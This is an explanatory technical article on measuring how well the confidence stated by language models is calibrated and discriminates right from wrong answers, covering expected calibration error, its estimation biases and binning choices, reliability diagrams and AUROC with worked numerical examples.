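# Calibration and Discrimination in the Confidence That Language Models State

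## What are the two ways a stated confidence can be right or wrong?

The confidence that a large language model states in its answers can be right or wrong in two ways, calibration and discrimination. If a user asks a model for the capital of Australia and then asks how sure it is, the model will give a number, such as 80%. The numbers are calibrated if, over many answers at 80%, about 80% are right, and likewise at every other level. They discriminate if right answers tend to receive higher numbers than wrong ones. A model can have either property without the other, and a user needs both. Poor calibration leads the user to misread the number, as Servajean and Servajean (2026) point out in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, and without any discrimination the number can't help the user decide which answer to trust.

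Developers seldom publish calibration figures. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) reviewed the public reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The reports gave results on dozens of benchmarks but none on calibration. OpenAI's earlier report on GPT-4 did include calibration results.

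### The answer, the label and the number

To measure either property, a researcher needs a set of questions and, for each one, the model's answer, its stated confidence and a correctness label, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. In a multiple-choice test, the label comes from the answer key. In mathematics, a program can compare the model's final answer with the known solution, as Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) do in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*. Researchers have not yet agreed on a rule for labelling long replies to open questions, where many different answers are acceptable. This is one reason so much of the evidence comes from quizzes, exams and mathematics problems.

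Researchers get the stated confidence by making a further request. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) gives the exact wording of one. After the model answers, the researchers ask it in a separate call for an integer from 0 to 100 "based on how likely your answer is to be correct", explain what 0, 70 and 100 mean, and forbid any other output. They then divide the integer by 100. For multiple-choice questions, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, instead ask for a probability for every option, rescale the probabilities if they do not add up to 1, and use the probability of the model's chosen option as its confidence.

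### Three models and the same 100 answers

Suppose three models give the same answers to the same 100 questions, 60 of them right, and differ only in the confidence they state. Model A states 60% for every answer. Model B states 99% for 50 of the answers, of which 48 are right, and 90% for the other 50, of which 12 are right. Model C divides the answers into the same two groups but states 96% for the first and 24% for the second.

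| | Strong half (48 of 50 right) | Weak half (12 of 50 right) | Average confidence | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Model B | 99% | 90% | 94.5% | 60% |
| Model C | 96% | 24% | 60% | 60% |

Model A is perfectly calibrated because it states 60% confidence in every answer and 60% of its answers are right. It does not discriminate at all, since right and wrong answers get the same number. Someone with time to check only 20 of the 100 answers would have to pick them at random. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense make the same point with a model that always states 0.7 and is right 70% of the time.

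Model B discriminates well. It gives 99% confidence to 48 of its 60 right answers and to only 2 of its 40 wrong ones. A user who rechecked every answer below 99% would go through 50 answers and catch 38 of the 40 errors. But a user who took the numbers at face value would expect only 5 errors among the 50 answers given 90%, when there are 38. In Servajean and Servajean's extreme example of the same fault, a respondent who puts 100% on every right answer and 99% on every wrong one discriminates perfectly but is wildly overconfident about each mistake.

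Model C both discriminates between right and wrong answers and is calibrated. It ranks the answers exactly as Model B does, so it discriminates equally well. Discrimination depends on the order of the numbers, so the 9-point gap between Model B's two levels counts as much as the 72-point gap between Model C's. Model C is also calibrated because the number at each of its levels matches the share of right answers. Two of its 50 answers at 96% are wrong, as expected when 96% are right. Calibration is a property of groups of answers, not of a single answer. If Z is the correctness label and C is the confidence, calibration requires Pr(Z = 1 | C = c) = c at every level c that the model uses.

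Model B's high numbers are close to what real models produce. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) tested six models on a scale from 0 to 100 and found that each used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated a confidence of exactly 100 on 68.4% of the items, and GPT-5.2 gave 95 most often. Wang and colleagues sampled ten responses per question from three smaller open models. Fewer than 5% of the responses had a stated confidence below 0.5, and most of the numbers were near the top of the scale for both wrong and right answers.

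Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed something like Model A's failure in mathematics. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) asked models for their confidence both before and after they solved a problem. The confidence that Sonnet 4.6 stated beforehand had an AUROC of 0.500 ± 0.092. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 means no discrimination. The confidence it stated afterwards had an AUROC of 0.791. The gain from asking afterwards varied across subjects and was modest for factual recall, so the mathematics result should not be taken as typical.

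Models A and C would get the same perfect mark on a test of calibration alone. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a milder case. It compares stated confidence with a score from the model's internals and a score from "behavioral consensus". The average gap between confidence and accuracy was about 4 percentage points for all three, too close to tell apart. Yet the behavioural score had more than double the resolution of stated confidence, meaning that accuracy varied much more between its levels. The comparison of gaps is rough because the pooled figures cover different questions for each kind of score.

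### How to read a reliability diagram

Calibration is usually shown with a reliability diagram. Researchers group answers by confidence and plot one point per group, with the group's average confidence on the horizontal axis and its share of correct answers on the vertical axis. A point on the diagonal means that confidence matches accuracy, a point below it means overconfidence, and a point above it means underconfidence.

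Model A has one point on the diagonal (60% confidence, 60% right). Model C has two points on it (96% confidence, 96% right, and 24% confidence, 24% right). Model B also has two points, one just below the diagonal (99% confidence, 96% right) and one far below it (90% confidence, 24% right). Model B's points are at the same heights as Model C's but farther to the right.

The diagram shows discrimination less directly, through the heights of the points. Model A's point sits at the overall accuracy of 60%, so its confidence does not separate good answers from bad. Models B and C each have one point 36 percentage points above that level and one 36 points below it, with the higher point to the right. Readers also need to know how many answers each point represents, because a point that stands out may represent only five. Many versions of the diagram show these counts in a small bar chart.

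Michael and colleagues drew such diagrams for 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. They used ten groups of equal width and an eleventh for answers at exactly 100%. Over all the sets, the models stated an average confidence of 88% and were right 79% of the time. These averages hide errors in opposite directions. Most of the models were overconfident on logic puzzles from the American law-school admission test and when judging whether a supplied answer was fabricated. On science trivia and school reading passages, most were underconfident. Calibration requires stated confidence to match accuracy at each level, so a model that is overconfident on some questions and underconfident on others can be poorly calibrated even if its average confidence equals its accuracy.

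LifeEval, one of the six sets, has no correctness labels. The model receives a person's sex and an age the person has already reached. It guesses the age at death and states how likely the guess is to be within a given number of years. Life tables from the US Social Security Administration give the true probability, so Michael and colleagues could compare the stated probability with it directly. For the narrowest range, one year either side of the guess, the models stated 34.2% on average, while the true figure was 9.6%.

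Reliability diagrams are hard to judge by eye, even with plenty of answers. Bröcker and Smith (2006), in *Increasing the Reliability of Reliability Diagrams*, attribute this to the uneven spread of the forecasts and the choice of groups. They add "consistency bars", which show how far a point could stray from the diagonal by chance if the stated probabilities were exactly right. For example, a model whose answers at 99% each had exactly a 99% chance of being right would still get 48 or fewer right out of 50 about 9% of the time, so the small gap at Model B's upper level may be chance. But chance can't plausibly explain 12 right out of 50 at 90%.

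The choice of groups is partly a matter of convenience. According to *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition* (Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe, 2008), early studies of weather forecasts made one group for each probability that the forecasters issued, and wider bins became common later. Language models use so few distinct numbers that the older method will often work for them too.

### Where the distinction comes from

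Weather forecasters faced this problem early because they had to give probabilities for events that then either happened or did not. In 1965 the US National Weather Service began adding the probability of rain to its public forecasts nationwide. Forecasters graded such probabilities with a score that goes back to Glenn Brier in 1950, the mean squared difference between the probability and the outcome. Stephenson and colleagues credit Sanders (1963) and Allan Murphy (1971 and 1973) with splitting this score into parts. Murphy's *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973) has three parts: the uncertainty of the events, the reliability of the forecasts, and their resolution. Reliability is another name for calibration. Resolution is closely related to discrimination, and Zhu and Ebert treat resolution as independent of reliability in a short guide to checking forecasts.

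Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, concluded from American programmes that weather forecasters can state probabilities reliably, that is, with good calibration. *Diagnostic verification of probability forecasts* found the Weather Service's rain forecasts relatively well calibrated but lacking to some degree in resolution and discrimination. Model A corresponds to the extreme case, a forecaster who gives the local average chance of rain every morning.

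Psychologists came to a similar pair of ideas by asking people how sure they were of their own judgements. In *How to measure metacognition* (the ability to monitor one's own thinking), Fleming and Lau (2014) distinguish metacognitive sensitivity, how well a person's confidence separates their right judgements from their wrong ones, from metacognitive bias, their general tendency towards high or low confidence. They describe a woman who answers general-knowledge questions, gets 60% of them right, and rates her right answers at 90% and her errors at 80%. Her average rating is 86%, so she is much too confident, but she always rates her right answers above her errors, so she resembles Model B.

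These fields use some terms differently, which can confuse readers. Fleming and Lau list "reliability" as a synonym for sensitivity, whereas in weather forecasting it means calibration. Bias is also a less precise concept than calibration when a study measures it only by average confidence, as the opposite errors in the 11-model study show.

### Stated numbers and token probabilities

Language models offer a second source of confidence that the people in those psychology experiments did not. A model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, computing a probability for every token in its vocabulary at each step and selecting one. The product of the selected tokens' probabilities is the probability of the whole answer. For three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, the product is 0.684. Long answers get small products just because they are long, so researchers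 often take the T-th root of the product for an answer of T tokens. In this example, the cube root is about 0.88. Token confidence is any confidence score computed from these probabilities.

A model produces token probabilities whenever it generates text, but it states a confidence only when asked. It generates a stated confidence such as "80" by the same process as the answer, so the tokens in "80" have probabilities of their own. A token probability also applies only to a particular wording, so a model that spreads its probability over "Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra" may give each a modest share, although both are right. A stated confidence is supposed to be about the answer, however the model words it.

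Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense report that either number is sometimes well calibrated when the other is not. They add that people who use a chatbot see only the text. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) also warn in their textbook, *Agentic Large Language Models*, that the two numbers do not measure the same thing.

Introspective access is a separate property. A report has it when it depends on the model's own internal state and so gives information that an outside observer lacks. Calibration and discrimination compare numbers with correctness labels, regardless of where the numbers came from, so an outsider could do well on both just by noticing which kinds of question the model gets wrong.

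## How is calibration measured, and how far can expected calibration error be trusted?

The most common measure of calibration, expected calibration error (ECE), reduces a reliability diagram to one number. It is the average vertical distance between the points and the diagonal, with each point weighted by the number of answers it represents:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|

The sum runs over the groups of answers, or bins. Bin b contains n_b of the N answers, acc(b) is the share of those that are right, and conf(b) is their average confidence. Most papers use ten or fifteen bins of equal width between 0 and 1.

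Model A has one occupied bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 60%, so its ECE is 0. Model C has two occupied bins with no gap in either, so its ECE is also 0. Model B has a gap of 0.03 on the 50 answers at 99% and 0.66 on the 50 at 90%, so its ECE is 0.5 × 0.03 + 0.5 × 0.66 = 0.345. ECE therefore shows that Model B is miscalibrated but, like any measure of calibration alone, doesn't distinguish Model A from Model C.

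Ideally, we would measure the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy at that confidence, over all the answers it might give. This is the average of |Pr(Z = 1 | C) − C|, which *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2022) calls the true calibration error. It can't be observed, because a finite test shows only some right and wrong answers at each level of confidence. The paper suggests reading the E in ECE as "estimated". The estimate can be too high or too low, for different reasons.

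### Sampling noise makes a perfect model look imperfect

Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 200 answers, 20 in each of ten bins. In the bin around 45%, 9 of the 20 answers should be right on average, but 7 or 12 would not be unusual. The share of n answers that are right has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n), which here is √(0.45 × 0.55/20) = 0.111. A normally distributed quantity lies on average about 0.8 standard deviations from its mean (exactly √(2/π)), so the gap between confidence and accuracy in this bin will typically be about 0.09. The same calculation gives 0.04 for the bin around 95%. ECE averages the sizes of the gaps, so gaps in opposite directions don't cancel, and this model's ECE will typically be about 0.07 even though it is perfectly calibrated.

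With 20,000 answers instead of 200, each bin holds 100 times as many, so the standard deviations shrink to a tenth and a perfectly calibrated model's ECE is about 0.007. When N answers are spread evenly over B bins, sampling noise alone gives such a model an ECE of roughly 0.32 × √(B/N). A measured ECE is evidence of miscalibration only if it exceeds this level.

The three example models are tidier than real ones in this respect. If each answer's stated confidence were its true chance of being right, Model C's ECE on a new set of 100 questions would average about 0.035, and Model A's would average about 0.04.

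Roelofs and colleagues ran a version of this calculation on realistic data. They took the confidence scores of an image classifier, simulated a perfectly calibrated model with the same spread of scores, and computed its ECE on 200 examples a million times over. The ECE was well above zero as a rule. They also found that the upward bias gets worse as the true error gets smaller, which is awkward because developers most want a precise figure when they are close to success. In a further simulation, with a 5% rate of false alarms, it took more than 10,000 examples to detect a calibration error of 2%. With fewer than 500, only errors above 10% were reliably detectable. (Their figures use the root of the average squared gap, which punishes large gaps more than ECE does.)

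Many tests of stated confidence have between a few hundred and a thousand or so questions.

### Errors cancel inside a bin

Binning can also hide miscalibration. Suppose a model states 91% confidence in 50 answers, all of them right, and 99% in another 50, of which 45 are right. It is underconfident by 9 points in the first group and overconfident by 9 points in the second. With ten bins of equal width, all 100 answers fall in the bin from 0.9 to 1. Average confidence and accuracy in that bin are both 95%, so the ECE is 0. If a bin edge separated the two groups, the ECE would be 0.09.

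Splitting a bin can raise the ECE or leave it unchanged but can never lower it, since the only effect is to stop errors from cancelling. Splitting also leaves fewer answers in each bin and so adds noise. Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, worked out how the two effects trade off. For equal-width bins, they showed that the average distance between ECE and the true calibration error is at most

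(1 + L)/B + √(2B ln 2 / N),

where L is the fastest rate at which accuracy can change with confidence. The first term is the cost of lumping different answers together and falls as bins are added. The second is sampling noise and grows with the square root of B/N, like the rough formula above, although the guarantee is much looser: for 200 answers in ten bins it allows 0.26 where the typical noise is 0.07.

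The sum is smallest when the number of bins grows with the cube root of the number of answers. With L = 1, the minimum is at about 13 bins for 200 answers and 61 for 20,000. These counts minimise a worst-case bound, so they are a guide to how fast to add bins but may not be the best choice for a particular test. Futami and Fujisawa also conclude, more generally, that a binned ECE is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true error, even on average, because cancellation pushes ECE down and noise pushes it up.

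### Models state a few round numbers

The mathematics above was developed for classifiers whose scores can take almost any value, but language models tend to state only a few confidence values. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) gave six models at least 800 questions each from MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects), GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). The models rated their confidence from 0 ("no confidence") to 100 ("absolute certainty"). For every model, the three most frequent numbers made up between 78.2% and 92.1% of all ratings.

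A single confidence level can therefore account for nearly all of the ECE. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated a confidence of 100 for 68.4% of its answers, but only 79% of those were right, so that level alone contributes 0.684 × 0.21 = 0.144 to an ECE that Dai and Wang report as 0.15. For GPT-5.2, the answers with a stated confidence of 95 contribute about half of an ECE of 0.08.

Heaping also makes the placement of the bin edges matter more. On the standard scale, between 89% and 97% of the ratings were multiples of five. Ten equal bins have edges at multiples of ten, and twenty have edges at multiples of five, so much of the data lies exactly on an edge. Papers differ on which bin these answers belong in. Futami and Fujisawa put 0.9 in the bin below it, and *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) puts it in the bin above. If the 50 underconfident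 answers in the cancellation example had 90% confidence instead of 91%, the first rule would give an ECE of 0.095 and the second 0.005.

Dai and Wang recomputed ECE on MMLU for two of their models with different bins:

| Model and scale | 10 equal-width bins | 15 equal-width bins | 20 equal-width bins | 10 equal-mass bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, 0–100 | 0.082 | 0.095 | 0.102 | 0.051 |
| GPT-5.2, 0–20 | 0.051 | 0.054 | 0.058 | 0.048 |
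| Llama 4 Maverick, 0–100 | 0.115 | 0.132 | 0.145 | 0.078 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, 0–20 | 0.082 | 0.085 | 0.089 | 0.075 |

On the standard scale, GPT-5.2's ECE doubles from 0.051 to 0.102 with no change in the answers or the confidence. The direction of these effects is more reliable than their exact size because the paper's figures are inconsistent. GPT-5.2's ECE for the standard scale on MMLU is 0.07 in one table and 0.082 in others, and the change from 10 to 20 bins is at most 13% in the text but 24% in the table.

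The last column uses equal-mass bins, which each hold the same number of answers. Roelofs and colleagues found these less biased than equal-width bins in every comparison they made, because image classifiers give most examples very high scores, which leaves the lower equal-width bins nearly empty. Equal-mass bins are harder to use with stated confidence, where hundreds of answers may share one value and have to be split between bins.

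Model A is perfectly calibrated and states 60% confidence in all 100 of its answers. A program that sorts them by confidence and cuts the list into ten groups of ten will put a random tenth of the answers in each group. Some groups will have eight right and others four, so the ECE will average a little over 0.11 despite the perfect calibration. The code published with *AssertBench* (2025), a benchmark of how firmly models stand by their own judgement, also sorts answers by confidence, but it cuts them into blocks of 50 and takes the root of the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy. A perfectly calibrated model that always stated 90% would score about 0.04 by this method however many questions it answered, because the block size is fixed.

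Equal-mass bins lowered the ECE in Dai and Wang's study but raised it in *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026). In the latter, the median ECE rose from 0.073 to 0.123 for Claude Fable 5.1 and from 0.075 to 0.156 for Claude Sonnet 5, but hardly changed for Jev, a decision model with nearly continuous scores (0.157 to 0.154). The paper attributes part of the Claude models' advantage to their use of a few round numbers. It describes the ordering of the models as stable, and Claude Opus 5 does stay ahead of Jev under every binning scheme, but Sonnet 5's lead over Jev vanishes on these figures. The two studies could get opposite results because equal-mass bins can either raise or lower the ECE of heaped data. They can raise it by cutting through ties or by separating common high values whose calibration errors had cancelled out in the top bin,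 and lower it by merging scattered low values into one bin.

### Grouping by the stated value

The weather forecasters' older method, which groups answers by the exact confidence stated, avoids these problems. Overconfidence at one number can't cancel underconfidence at another, and there are no bin edges or bin counts to choose. Noise remains, but a rarely stated number has little effect, because one that a model states for 3 answers out of 1,000 adds at most 0.003 to the ECE. The method gives Models A, B and C the same ECEs as before (0, 0.345 and 0), and gives 0.09 in the cancellation example.

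Reporting the error at each confidence level shows where the errors lie, which an average conceals. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) does this, and for almost all the models the error was largest at the two highest levels. GPT-5.2 was an exception, with an error of only 0.008 at the top level. Claude Opus 4.5 had an error of 0.05 at the top level but 0.22 at its worst level. The error at a model's worst level is called the maximum calibration error, and Wang (2023), in the survey *Calibration in Deep Learning*, considers it particularly important in high-risk uses. On small tests it is noisier than ECE, because a level with five answers counts as much as one with 500.

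Changing the scale is another way to deal with heaping. Dai and Wang varied the number of steps (0–5, 0–10, 0–20, 0–50 and 0–100), the lower limit (20, 40 or 60 instead of 0) and the regularity of the range (0–73 or 3–38, for example). The 0–20 scale gave the lowest ECE for all six models. Averaged over the three sets of questions, GPT-5.2's ECE fell from 0.08 to 0.05 and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 0.15 to 0.11. The choice of bins also mattered much less on this scale (see the table). One reason may be that its 21 values correspond to the multiples of five that the models were already using on the 0–100 scale.

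Raising the lower limit to 60 did not make the models use more of the new range, and the central 90% of Qwen3-30B's ratings covered only 3.1% of it. On the 3–38 scale, the models still favoured multiples of five, and up to 21% of Qwen3-30B's replies were outside the permitted range. Dai and Wang think models favour round numbers because they are common in training text. They found that, in two open models, multiples of five held 92% to 94% of the probability of the most likely rating tokens, and that this share closely follows the share of round ratings. But a model draws its rating from those same probabilities, so the two shares were bound to agree, and the source of the preference is still unknown. Their results also come from prompts that asked for no reasoning about confidence.

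### Answers that come with no number

ECE covers only answers with a confidence score. When a model replies "fairly sure", repeats its answer, or otherwise gives no number that a program can read, researchers usually drop the answer. The AssertBench code does this before sorting, and Dai and Wang excluded replies that did not follow the required format.

Dropping answers that have no readable confidence can change ECE a lot if those answers differ from the rest. Suppose Model B gives no readable number for half of the answers it would have put at 90%, and 6 of the remaining 25 are right. The ECE over the 75 answers left is (50 × 0.03 + 25 × 0.66)/75 = 0.24, down from 0.345, even though the model is no better calibrated.

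Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, measured how often open models of 1 to 8 billion parameters fail to state a readable confidence. They asked the models 500 questions from each of five benchmarks under five wordings of the prompt, then asked in a second call for a probability between 0 and 1. For most models and wordings, they could read nearly all the replies. But with one paraphrased prompt, Mistral-7B-Instruct gave a readable number for only 0.2% of questions on film-review sentiment, 0.6% on news topics and 4.6% on logical inference. Under three other wordings, at least 80% of the same model's replies were readable in 12 of the 15 combinations of benchmark and wording. An average over all the wordings would have been a moderate 60% to 70%, hiding these failures, so they report the share of readable replies separately for each model, benchmark and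 wording, and exclude any combination below 80% from their averages.

Missing confidence values also distort comparisons between kinds of confidence. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* had stated confidence for 1,166 answers but had each of its two other signals for about 2,400. Only 842 questions had all three. Restricting the comparison to these questions makes it fair, but the smaller sample may no longer be typical.

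### Estimators that repair ECE

Statisticians have proposed several replacements for the standard formula, and each deals with some of its faults.

In a bin of n answers with accuracy a, noise inflates the squared gap between confidence and accuracy by about a(1 − a)/(n − 1) on average, and the debiased estimator subtracts that amount. Model B's answers at 99% have a squared gap of 0.0009, of which noise accounts for 0.0008, leaving about 0.0001. Its answers at 90% have a squared gap of 0.436 and lose only 0.004. The estimator corrects squared gaps, like those in the Brier score, but does not correct for cancellation.

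Roelofs and colleagues proposed a second estimator, the monotone sweep, which chooses the number of bins from the data. It assumes that accuracy never falls as confidence rises, and that any observed fall is noise. It starts with two equal-mass bins and adds one at a time, stopping as soon as some bin has lower accuracy than the bin below it. In their simulations on realistic image classifiers, its average bias was about a third smaller than that of the debiased estimator. The debiased estimator did better for perfectly calibrated models, so the choice depends on how well calibrated the model is expected to be. Both work best with equal-mass bins, so tied confidence values need care.

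Smooth ECE uses no bins. It averages the difference between label and confidence over neighbouring answers, giving nearer ones more weight, so a shift from 0.899 to 0.901 can't move an answer abruptly from one group to another. The data determine the width of the neighbourhood. According to *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025), the width is set equal to the resulting error, and a program can find it by repeatedly halving the search range. Errors within the neighbourhood still cancel in part, so in the example with 91% and 99%, smooth ECE would lie between 0 and 0.09. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test of models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, reports an ordinary ten-bin ECE and adds smooth reliability diagrams because that ECE is sensitive to the number of bins. Smoothing doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate, though. Of the methods Roelofs and colleagues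 tested, an older kernel method was the least biased for perfectly calibrated models but by far the most biased for realistic ones.

Isotonic reliability diagrams, introduced in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020), use the same assumption as the monotone sweep, that accuracy does not fall as confidence rises. The procedure starts with the accuracy at each confidence value. Wherever accuracy falls from one value to the next higher one, it pools the two and gives both their joint accuracy, and it repeats this until accuracy no longer falls anywhere. The pooled values form flat stretches in the diagram, which can be read as bins determined by the data. With enough data the curve converges on the true one, which nobody had proved for ordinary binned diagrams. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021) adds bands to the curve that serve the same purpose as Bröcker and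 Smith's consistency bars.

The assumption can hide real miscalibration. In the cancellation example, answers at 91% are all right and answers at 99% are right 90% of the time. The procedure treats this reversal as noise and assigns both groups an accuracy of 95%, so each is 4 points off and the calibration error is 0.04. Grouping by stated value gives 0.09, and a single bin gives 0. With only five wrong answers in the data, either 0.04 or 0.09 could be nearer the truth.

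Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, measure miscalibration by how much someone who saw only a model's confidence numbers could improve them. They divide the answers into five parts and use four to learn a rule for correcting the numbers. On the fifth part, they check only whether the rule would move each number up or down. An answer scores its confidence minus its label if the rule would lower the number, and its label minus its confidence if the rule would raise it. They repeat this with each part held out in turn and average the scores. For Model B the rule would lower both levels, and the average is again about 0.345. For a perfectly calibrated model the rule's corrections are unrelated to the held-out labels, so the scores average near 0 instead of 0.07. A bad rule can only lower the expected result, so V-ECE is on average a lower bound on the true error. A variant also separates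 overconfidence from underconfidence, which in the cancellation example would be 0.045 each.

Berta and colleagues compared V-ECE with 16 other estimators on 176 yes-or-no classifiers, using simulated labels so that they knew the true error. Most estimators that fit and measure on the same answers overestimated the error in 69% to 98% of trials, while the versions of V-ECE did so in 13% to 34%. When the error was defined as the average absolute gap, V-ECE typically recovered 84% of the true value and was no more accurate than ordinary ECE with 15 equal-mass bins. The older estimators were also better at ranking the classifiers on each data set. All the classifiers worked on tabular data and gave fine-grained scores, so they did not test V-ECE on stated confidence that is heaped on a few values. Grouping answers by stated value is much easier to check by hand, and it is a reasonable first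 choice for a model that uses 20 confidence values, provided the test is large enough to keep the noise small.

### When the choice of estimator changes the conclusion

The estimator matters most when two errors are small and close together. On the 842 questions in the *Measurement Validity* study, stated confidence and a score read from the model's internals were practically tied with ten bins, with ECEs of 0.0326 and 0.0338. With fifteen bins the figures were 0.0366 and 0.0500, and stated confidence looked clearly better. By the rough formula above, a perfectly calibrated model with 842 answers spread evenly over ten bins would have an ECE of about 0.035, so the ten-bin figures are not good evidence that either score is miscalibrated, let alone that one is better than the other. Stated confidence also had an advantage because it stayed near the overall accuracy, as Model A did, and this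 has little to do with knowing which answers were right. Only 28% of the answers were right, and in nine of the ten combinations compared, stated confidence after correction never went above 50%.

Small errors in estimating calibration error matter when developers choose between methods of correcting a model's confidence. Roelofs and colleagues compared three such methods on each of ten image classifiers, using a careful estimate of the true calibration error to decide which was best. Choosing the method with the lowest standard ECE gave the best one for three of the ten classifiers, and using the monotone sweep estimate instead gave it for seven.

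A ranking by expected calibration error can stay the same even if the error values change with the number of bins. Dai and Wang's 0–20 scale did better than the 0–50 and 0–100 scales with 10, 15 and 20 bins, although the size of its lead changed.

Large calibration errors show up under any sensible estimator. In *Unsure but Certain* (2026), diffusion language models, which fill in a text in several passes instead of writing it from left to right, had an average confidence of 0.98 on GSM8K and an ECE of about 0.61. A corrected score, fitted on labelled answers, reduced the ECE to about 0.12, and the improvement held with both equal-width and equal-mass bins at 10, 15 and 20 bins. On MMLU-Pro, a hard test with ten options per question, Karmakar and Chatterjee's five main models answered 16% to 29% of questions correctly, and their stated confidence had ECEs between 0.61 and 0.78. Noise in a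 ten-bin ECE with 500 questions is about 0.045, and no choice of bins could explain the rest of these errors.

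## How is discrimination measured, and what can inflate it?

Models A and C both have an ECE of 0, but AUROC, the chance that a right answer outranks a wrong one, tells them apart. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) gives the formula, in which ties count half, as

AUROC = Pr(C⁺ > C⁻) + ½ Pr(C⁺ = C⁻),

where C⁺ is the confidence of a randomly chosen right answer and C⁻ that of a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 1 means that every right answer ranks above every wrong one, and an AUROC below 0.5 means that wrong answers tend to get the higher numbers.

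### AUROC by hand

To compute AUROC, pair every right answer with every wrong one. Each of the three example models has 60 right answers and 40 wrong ones, so there are 2,400 pairs. All of Model A's pairs tie, and its AUROC is 0.5. Model B's pairs fall into four groups:

| Right answer at | Wrong answer at | Pairs | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 48 × 38 = 1,824 | 1,824 |
| 99% | 99% | 48 × 2 = 96 | 48 |
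| 90% | 90% | 12 × 38 = 456 | 228 |
| 90% | 99% | 12 × 2 = 24 | 0 |

The credit adds up to 2,100 out of 2,400, so Model B's AUROC is 0.875. Model C has the same pairs, except that 96% replaces 99% and 24% replaces 90%, so its AUROC is also 0.875.

Ties get half credit because someone who had to pick the right answer from a tied pair could only guess. They matter a great deal for stated confidence because models use so few numbers. Nearly a quarter of Model B's pairs are ties, and dropping them would raise its AUROC to 0.987. A model that almost always gives the same number will have an AUROC near 0.5 unless its few exceptions are mostly errors. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) found AUROCs between 0.527 and 0.683 in small models whose stated confidence sat mostly at the top of the scale. All of the discrimination came from the 3% to 13% of replies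 below the top, which is little help in judging the rest.

AUROC depends only on the order of the stated confidences, so any strictly increasing rescaling leaves it unchanged, including the one that turns Model B into Model C. Merging confidence levels can change it. If a program recorded everything from 90% up as "high", all of Model B's answers would tie and its AUROC would fall to 0.5. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses AUROC rather than calibration measures because stated confidence is often on the wrong scale even when its order is informative. The drawback is that AUROC does not reflect Model B's overconfidence.

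The name is short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots the share of right answers at or above a confidence threshold against the share of wrong answers at or above it, as the threshold varies. For Model B, a threshold of 99% includes 80% of the right answers and 5% of the wrong ones, and a threshold of 90% includes every answer. The area under straight lines from the origin through these two points is 0.875, which matches the result of counting pairs.

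### Error against the share of questions answered

The error-coverage curve may be more practical for users because it shows how many errors remain when the model answers only the questions it is most confident about. It plots the error rate among the answered questions against the share answered, called the coverage. Models B and C have an error rate of 4% at half coverage and 40% at full coverage. Model A's error rate is 40% at any coverage.

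The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC, lower is better) depends on how many errors the model makes as well as on how its confidence ranks them. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), a DeepSeek model and a Claude Sonnet model both had an AURC of 0.0092 for their stated confidence on 99 trivia questions, although their AUROCs were 0.956 and 0.937.

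Many papers instead plot accuracy against the share of answers rejected, so that a larger area is better. When a model states only a few round numbers as its confidence, this curve has only a few real points, and the area depends on how a program interpolates between them. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, compared two methods. Linear interpolation joins the points with straight lines, while stepwise interpolation holds accuracy constant until the next threshold that a user could set.

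Model A's curve has one measured point, an accuracy of 60% with nothing rejected. By convention, accuracy is 100% when everything is rejected. The area under a straight line between these two points is 0.80, while the stepwise area is 0.60, which equals the model's accuracy. Linear interpolation therefore adds 0.20 to Model A's area even though its confidence carries no information. For Models B and C, the linear area is 0.88 and the stepwise area is 0.78.

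Merdjanovska and colleagues ran Qwen3-32B, an open model, on four classification tasks, such as judging the sentiment of film reviews, and took its confidence from five sources:

| Source of confidence | Linear area | Stepwise area | Rank, linear → stepwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among four sampled answers | 0.808 | 0.683 | 1 → 5 |
| Stated confidence | 0.758 | 0.713 | 2 → 4 |
| Stated confidence when asked for two guesses | 0.757 | 0.731 | 3 → 2 |
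| Stated confidence averaged over four samples | 0.741 | 0.734 | 4 → 1 |
| Token confidence | 0.723 | 0.723 | 5 → 3 |

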